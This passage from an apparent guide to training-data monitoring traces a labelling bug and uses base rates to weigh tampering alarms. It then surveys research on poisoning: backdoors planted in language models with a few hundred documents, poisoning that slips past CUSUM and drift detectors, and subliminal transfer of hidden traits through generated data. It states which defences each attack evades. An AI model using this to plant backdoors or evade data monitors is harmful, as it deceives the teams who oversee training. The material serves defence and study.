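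### Read the records and check the change log

Statistics can't show whether the classifier or the labels are wrong, so someone has to read the comments. An Arabic speaker gets the 50 comments where the classifier's prediction most confidently contradicts the recorded label, plus 50 random ones each from the suspicious group and from the other Arabic comments. The comments are shuffled and their labels hidden, so the reader can't guess which answer the engineer expects. The most confident contradictions are the quickest to understand. For example, one comment labelled "harmful" congratulates a goalkeeper. The random samples show how far the problem extends, as the reader disagrees with 47 of the 50 labels from the suspicious group and 2 of the 50 from the other Arabic comments.

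Supplier C's change log shows that on June 19 it released a version of its labelling app that mirrors the screen for right-to-left languages. The company's own log has no entry for that day. The update swapped the positions of the two buttons, but the app still recorded the left one as "harmful".

A matching date is good evidence, but many other things could have changed the same day, so the engineer asks the supplier to label ten test comments in both the old and new versions. The new version reverses all ten labels. If the explanation is right, the supplier's Arabic labels since July 1 should also be reversed, and a quick check confirms that they are.

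Real investigations often take much longer because nobody has connected the logs to the monitors. One practitioner interviewed by Leest and colleagues spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing an increase in false positives to a configuration change in data collection. Another practitioner's team took a few months to notice that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Teams recorded versions, but nobody automatically compared version changes with shifts in the data. Listing every change from the days before an alarm, including suppliers' changes, would be an easy improvement.

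### How likely is tampering?

When the first alarm fired, the engineer couldn't know that the cause was a software bug. To estimate the chance of tampering, she needs its base rate, which is how often it happens at all. Suppose that someone tampers with one batch in 1,000, and that a check catches 80% of tampered batches and has a 1% false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem,

P(tampering | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.8) / (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 7%

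The same calculation is easier to follow with 100,000 batches:

| | Tampered | Untouched |
|---|---|---|
| All batches | 100 | 99,900 |
| First check fires | 80 | 999 |
| Both checks fire | 64 | 10 |

After one alarm, the chance of tampering is 80 / 1,079, or about 7%. If a second, independent check with the same rates also fires, the chance rises to 64 / 74, or about 86%. But requiring both alarms before investigating would miss 36 of the 100 tampered batches, so it is better to investigate after the first alarm and run the second check as part of the investigation.

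The 86% figure assumes that the checks are independent, but real checks rarely are. Two monitors may share an unusual reference batch, or both may react to the same football tournament. If half of the first check's false alarms also set off the second, about 500 untouched batches would trigger both, and the chance of tampering after two alarms would be 11%. Gold items and a reference classifier are a better pair than two tests on the same column, because their errors have different sources.

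Accidental faults are a bigger complication. Suppose 5% of batches contain one, and each check catches 80% of those as well.

| | One check fires | Both checks fire |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that something is wrong | 81% | 99.7% |
| Chance of tampering | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The second check makes the engineer almost certain that the data is faulty, but hardly changes the chance that somebody caused the fault on purpose. An accident rate of 5% isn't especially high, since at least 17% of days were bad in each of the Instagram datasets that Shankar and colleagues studied.

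Evidence of tampering therefore has to be something an accident would be unlikely to produce, such as an edit from an account whose owner was on holiday, or flips only in comments about one politician. Abruptness isn't enough, despite the NSA guidance described earlier, because the app bug also caused an abrupt change. The supplier should still find out who wrote and reviewed the faulty code, because a saboteur could have introduced the bug deliberately.

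The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. A program scans the data for distribution shifts and unusual labels, then a person reviews the scores and judges whether poisoning is likely. Human review is sensible given the numbers above, but the playbook ends there, with no next steps for either conclusion.

Low base rates are an old problem in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. A detector that caught all 20 of those records and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the rest would raise about ten false alarms a day, so only two-thirds of its alarms would be real. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills which suggests that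 most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that public health reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day abandoned them and went back to inspecting the data by hand. On quiet days, the reviewers also couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or the thresholds were wrong.

### Accept, repair or roll back

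Blocking good data also does harm, because the model in service gets older while the team investigates. Shankar and colleagues describe a tradeoff between leaving stale models in production by blocking too often and leaving broken ones there by blocking too rarely. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

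If q is the probability that the data is bad, a hold is worthwhile when

q × (cost of training on bad data) > (1 − q) × (cost of the hold)

Suppose a bad model would cost the company $50,000 and each day's delay costs $2,000. If q is 7%, the left side is about $3,700. The right side is about $1,850 for a one-day hold and $13,000 for a week, so the company should investigate for a day but not wait a week unless it finds more evidence. If q is 81%, as it was after one alarm in the example with accidental faults, a week's hold is easily justified. The calculation uses the chance that the data is bad for any reason, so the team can decide to block the data without first determining whether somebody tampered with it.

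Once the engineer has located the fault, she no longer has to block the whole release. She can set aside the 12,000 suspicious comments and train on the other 988,000 that afternoon. The remaining comments have to pass all the checks again first, in case she found only part of the problem. Setting the suspicious comments aside would also remove 40% of June's Arabic comments from supplier C, which might weaken the filter in Arabic.

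To see how much the fault matters, she trains a trial model on the unrepaired release without deploying it. Its accuracy on trusted comments is 91.6%, down from 92%, which could be mistaken for ordinary variation. On the Arabic comments, however, accuracy is 78%, down from 91%. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends this kind of comparison, checking for losses in specific areas as well as overall.

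The company then has three choices, and it can make different ones for different parts of the release:

- **Accept.** The football comments are real and correctly labelled, so they stay. The engineer records the tournament as the reason, so that colleagues know why June looks different.
- **Repair.** The app reversed every label in the suspicious group, so reversing them again restores the annotators' choices. She selects the records by app version and reverses all of them. Reversing only those that the classifier disagrees with would replace the annotators' judgement with the classifier's. An Arabic speaker then relabels a random 300 to confirm that the error rate is back to about 5%.
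- **Roll back.** If she couldn't find the cause or tell which records it affected, she would keep the May model and data until she could.

Rolling back works only if the older version is sound. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, warns that previous models may have the same problem, which can make a replacement difficult to build. Here the engineer checks supplier C's Arabic labels from May and finds the usual 8% disagreement. If the bug had been there since January, she would have needed to use the December release or repair six months of data.

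The repaired release gets a new version number, a new signed manifest and a note describing the change. The faulty version stays in the archive, marked as faulty, because someone may later need to know what a model trained on it learned. Anyone who has already downloaded the faulty version needs a warning. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends closer monitoring during recovery and a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident.

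At the review, the engineer points out that the company could have found the bug much sooner from the gold items. The affected group included two a day, so it had four by the evening of June 20, most likely all mislabeled. At the usual 5% error rate, four wrong labels out of four would occur by chance about six times in a million. The company had checked gold items once a month across the whole release, and now checks them daily for each supplier and language.

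## Which deliberate changes escape detection

The labelling bug in the last section affected 12,000 out of a million comments. Someone who tampers with data on purpose may need to change far fewer records, even in a very large dataset.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to implant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter.

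Researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

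Smaller experiments gave similar results for a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, and for fine-tuning with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

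In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters so that a trigger would make them issue a harmful command, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was a rare string, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of test prompts. When the trigger was a kind of ordinary text, the figure was 92.7%.

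With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with 250 documents, a tenth as many. Their number therefore applies to one simple behaviour and shouldn't be treated as a general minimum.

Some kinds of damage do depend on the percentage of data that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that random poisoning makes a model worse at predicting clean text, and that the loss of quality approximately follows a power law in the poisoned share. Making a model worse at everything would require corrupting much more of a large dataset than planting a single hidden response would.

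### Why a distribution monitor misses 250 documents

Suppose the largest training set contains 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, and 1% of them normally have some feature, such as being about cookery. The standard error of that share is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 260,000,000) ≈ 0.000006

If all 250 poisoned documents have the feature, they raise the share by about

250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.000001

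The standard error is about six times the shift. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag this change about 5.3% of the time, so it is almost useless here. The test would have an 80% chance of detecting the change only if the saboteur added about 4,500 such documents.

The outlook improves for rarer features, because the same 250 documents then stand out against a smaller number.

| Normal share of documents with the feature | Expected number | Standard deviation | 250 extra documents, in standard deviations |
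|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,600,000 | 1,604 | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 26,000 | 161 | 1.6 |
| 0.0001% | 260 | 16 | 16 |

These figures overstate how well the monitor detects changes, because they assume that the normal share is known exactly and that documents are independent. Real web crawls differ from one another much more than they would by chance.

Canaries can't detect added documents. Even if the saboteur altered 250 existing documents instead, a 95% chance of detection would require about 3.1 million canaries, according to the canary formula.

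### Counting strings that were never there before

Counting rare strings could find the same 250 documents. If a phrase never occurs in a reference set of 260 million documents, its normal frequency is very probably below 3 in 260 million. Finding it in 250 documents of the next set can't be chance. The count succeeds where the whole-distribution test fails because it measures a feature that ordinary documents lack, rather than one that millions of them share.

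Deciding which new strings matter is the hard part. Every crawl brings new website templates and new names of products, storms and politicians, and many of these will appear in more than 250 documents. A person or a program has to sort through them. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, hundreds of tokens of gibberish followed each trigger, so a reader who opened a few of the documents would have noticed something wrong. A backdoor with a more plausible response would take longer to recognise.

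The count also works only if the reference set is clean. If the poisoned pages were already online when the team collected that set, the phrase won't show up as new. The count also misses changes of tone or opinion that have no trigger, because they don't repeat a particular string.

Poisoned documents are harder still to detect when the trigger is text people already write. Hu and colleagues point out that such a trigger contains no rare string to find, and they conclude that anomaly filters have little to detect. But their harmful command always included the same web address, so a count of new addresses might have found the poisoned documents, especially at the 0.1% rate, which corresponds to about 500,000 documents.

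### Poisoning against drift detectors

CUSUM charts detect small, lasting changes well, but they too miss changes below a certain size. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, studied world models, which predict what will happen when a robot or other agent acts. They altered a limited fraction of the recorded outcomes in the fine-tuning data, keeping the changes close to the size of the model's normal prediction errors. The agents then performed much worse at their tasks. A CUSUM-style screen failed to stop the attack, as did a filter for unusual records and a training method designed to tolerate bad data.

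Small alterations are hard to detect with the standard CUSUM settings. The chart takes 139 checks on average to detect a lasting shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with 465 checks between false alarms. An alarm is therefore little evidence of a shift smaller than that. A saboteur can also change the data slowly enough for a moving reference to absorb the changes, as described earlier.

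In the main experiments, the attacker had full access to the model and nobody had adapted the defences to this attack, so the result is best read as a worst case for a standard monitor.

Flipped labels caused a different problem for drift detectors. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested five classifiers that learned continuously from network traffic, with none, 40% or all of the training labels flipped. A detector called EDDM monitored each classifier's errors and raised an alarm when the errors began to occur closer together.

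| Classifier | Alarms with 0%, 40% and 100% flipped | Accuracy with 0%, 40% and 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13, 13, 10 | 94%, 94%, 6% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13, 13, 10 | 94%, 94%, 6% |
| Adaptive random forest | 13, 3, 10 | 94%, 84%, 6% |
| Leveraging bagging | 0, 15, 10 | 90%, 19%, 6% |
| Streaming random patches | 2, 5, 7 | 94%, 29%, 6% |

For three of the five classifiers, the detector raised more alarms on clean data than when every label was wrong. This is probably because it responds to changes in the error rate, and a fault present from the first record to the last doesn't cause one. Alarms increased for leveraging bagging and streaming random patches, the two classifiers that lost most of their accuracy at the 40% rate.

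Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. None coincided with a flipped label. In one run where they added noise to the inputs instead, 1 of 24 alarms coincided with an altered record. These counts are hard to interpret, because 40% of the training records in that run were altered, so about ten alarms should have coincided with one by chance. The totals in the table are clearer evidence, although they come from single runs on one dataset.

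### When the detector gets in the attacker's way

Malware changes constantly, so some security systems pair a malware classifier with a drift detector that picks out the most unusual new programs for a person to inspect. Malware must then fool the classifier and look ordinary enough to avoid inspection. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) tested poisoning against this combination on Windows and Android programs. All the poisoned training programs were harmless and correctly labelled, so checking labels wouldn't have exposed them.

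In most tests of poisoning against the classifier alone, more than 85% of the malware carrying the attacker's hidden pattern passed as harmless, and in several nearly all of it did. When the detector was used too, adding more poisoned programs sometimes made the attack less successful.

Some of these detectors compress each program into a short list of numbers, from which they must be able to reconstruct it, and measure how far it lies from the centre of its class. Space near the centre of the harmless class is limited, so as the number of poisoned programs grew, the detector had to spread them out to tell them apart. This moved programs with the hidden pattern further from the centre. In one Android test, increasing the number of poisoned programs from 500 to 4,000 raised the average distance from 1.72 to 2.35.

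Not every detector offered this protection. In related tests, where the attacker disguised malware without poisoning the training data, a detector built on the classifier's own internal representation was much easier to fool. A team that uses a model to monitor its data should probably avoid building that monitor from the model it protects.

The attacker in the experiment knew only 10% of the original training data and had to practise on substitute models, which favoured the defender. But every program added in retraining was poisoned, far more than most attackers could arrange.

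### Changes to the link between two features

Balanced label swaps leave the label counts unchanged, and the same method works for any two features. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) proves that someone can strengthen or weaken the link between two features without changing how common either one is. Suppose that glasses and smiles are unrelated in a dataset of 1,000 face photographs. The table shows the counts before and after tampering.

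| | Smiling | Not smiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 250 → 300 | 250 → 200 | 500 |
| No glasses | 250 → 200 | 250 → 300 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

A monitor that checks one column at a time misses a change that raises the correlation between wearing glasses and smiling from 0 to 0.2 but leaves half the people wearing glasses and half smiling. In experiments with celebrity faces and food pictures, image generators trained on data altered in this way reproduced the changed associations, and their image quality stayed about the same.

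A monitor that counts pairs of features would detect the change. In the example, the chi-squared statistic is 1,000 × 0.2² = 40, and a value that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion batches. The number of pairs makes this kind of monitoring difficult, since a table with 300 columns has 44,850 pairs and one with 20,000 columns has about 200 million.

Mohus and colleagues consider checking every pair infeasible in practice, which seems too pessimistic for a table of ordinary size. Computing 44,850 counts is quick, and a result of 40 would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for that many tests. Their objection is stronger for images and text, where features such as smiling aren't columns and a saboteur can choose one that nobody has thought to label. It is also stronger for links among three features, since 300 columns have about 4.5 million triples.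 A test that compares whole records, such as MMD or a classifier trained to tell old data from new, doesn't need a list of features, but it may have little power to detect one altered link among thousands.

### Traits passed on through generated data

Teams increasingly train models on text written by other models. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards answers containing anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining answers sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

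No schema check or keyword search would flag this data, because every record is a valid list of numbers. A statistical comparison does only slightly better. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to separate a teacher's lists from ordinary ones reached an AUC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. The paper concludes that the two sets aren't meaningfully separable.

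This is true for individual lists, but comparing large batches could show that something about the generator had changed, even though nobody could say which lists to remove. With 3,000 held-out lists of each kind, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.0075, so an AUC of 0.53 would be four standard errors above chance. With 200 of each, it would be only one. The team would also need lists from the same model without the trait, because a harmless software update might well change the lists more than a preference for cats does.

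Subliminal learning may leave other traces. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven language models through pretraining and tested how well each could pass on a preference for dogs. As the transfer improved, the first number in the teacher model's answers became less varied. A team could easily track this variation, but a drop could have many causes, and the finding comes from models with only 160 million parameters.

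Researchers disagree about how serious a threat the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on a fine-tuning method called LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student receiving the same system prompt in testing as in training. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the matching prompt, 20% with a different one and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, but they couldn't determine how it arises in OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

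A related attack appears to be more robust. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary questions and short answers instead of numbers. The teacher was instructed to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and filters removed every answer that seemed to refer to it. Students still picked up the preference, even those from a different model family than the teacher. In the original number experiments, transfer between families had mostly failed.

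Eleven defences applied to the data failed to stop the attack reliably. A word-frequency check, set to flag about 5% of ordinary records, flagged 4% to 5% of the poisoned ones. When another model rewrote every answer in the data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan on 60% of test questions, down from 80%. Even training a classifier on examples of the poisoned data and discarding everything it flagged stopped only one of four attacks.

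Success depended on the percentage of poisoned records rather than their number, unlike in the backdoor experiments. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This doesn't necessarily contradict Souly and colleagues, because clean documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger and so give the model little reason to unlearn the response, whereas every clean answer may weaken a general preference. Because the percentage matters, the attacker needs to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data. Most of the experiments used entirely poisoned data, as could happen if a team bought all its generated text from one supplier.

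### Do the checks raise an attacker's costs?

Monitors and canaries catch accidents and crude tampering, and they make other tampering harder. They were arguably never meant to stop the most careful saboteur.

There is good evidence that accidents and crude tampering can be caught. Earlier sections described monitors that found real faults at Microsoft and Meta, and most accidents are not disguised. The word-frequency check that failed against *Phantom Transfer* did remove every poisoned record from a dataset that used a conspicuous trigger word. Making a large model worse in general also requires corrupting enough of its training data that monitors can often detect the change.

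It is less certain that the checks hinder a careful attacker. The malware experiment supports the claim, since the detector limited how much poison was useful. But Hu, Hu and colleagues compared two styles of poisoned document and found that the one that was harder to filter worked on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% for the other. Draganov and colleagues found that answers which openly expressed a preference often passed it on less effectively than their filtered answers, though the open answers were produced by a different technique. In these cases, avoiding detection took some preparation but did not make the attack less effective.

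Attackers may find it harder to get data into the training set than to hide it. Anthropic argues that access is their main limit, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This offers limited protection for a public crawl, since anyone can publish pages and wait for them to be collected. To protect fine-tuning data, a team can restrict who adds records, keep each supplier's share small and sign every release.

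Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned records before the defender inspects the data and the model. The defender has this advantage only if the data and the model are still available to inspect. A team that archives each training set can search it again when researchers publish a new detection method, and the saboteur can't change the archived records to evade it. Keeping some of the monitored statistics secret also helps, because a saboteur can't plan around them.
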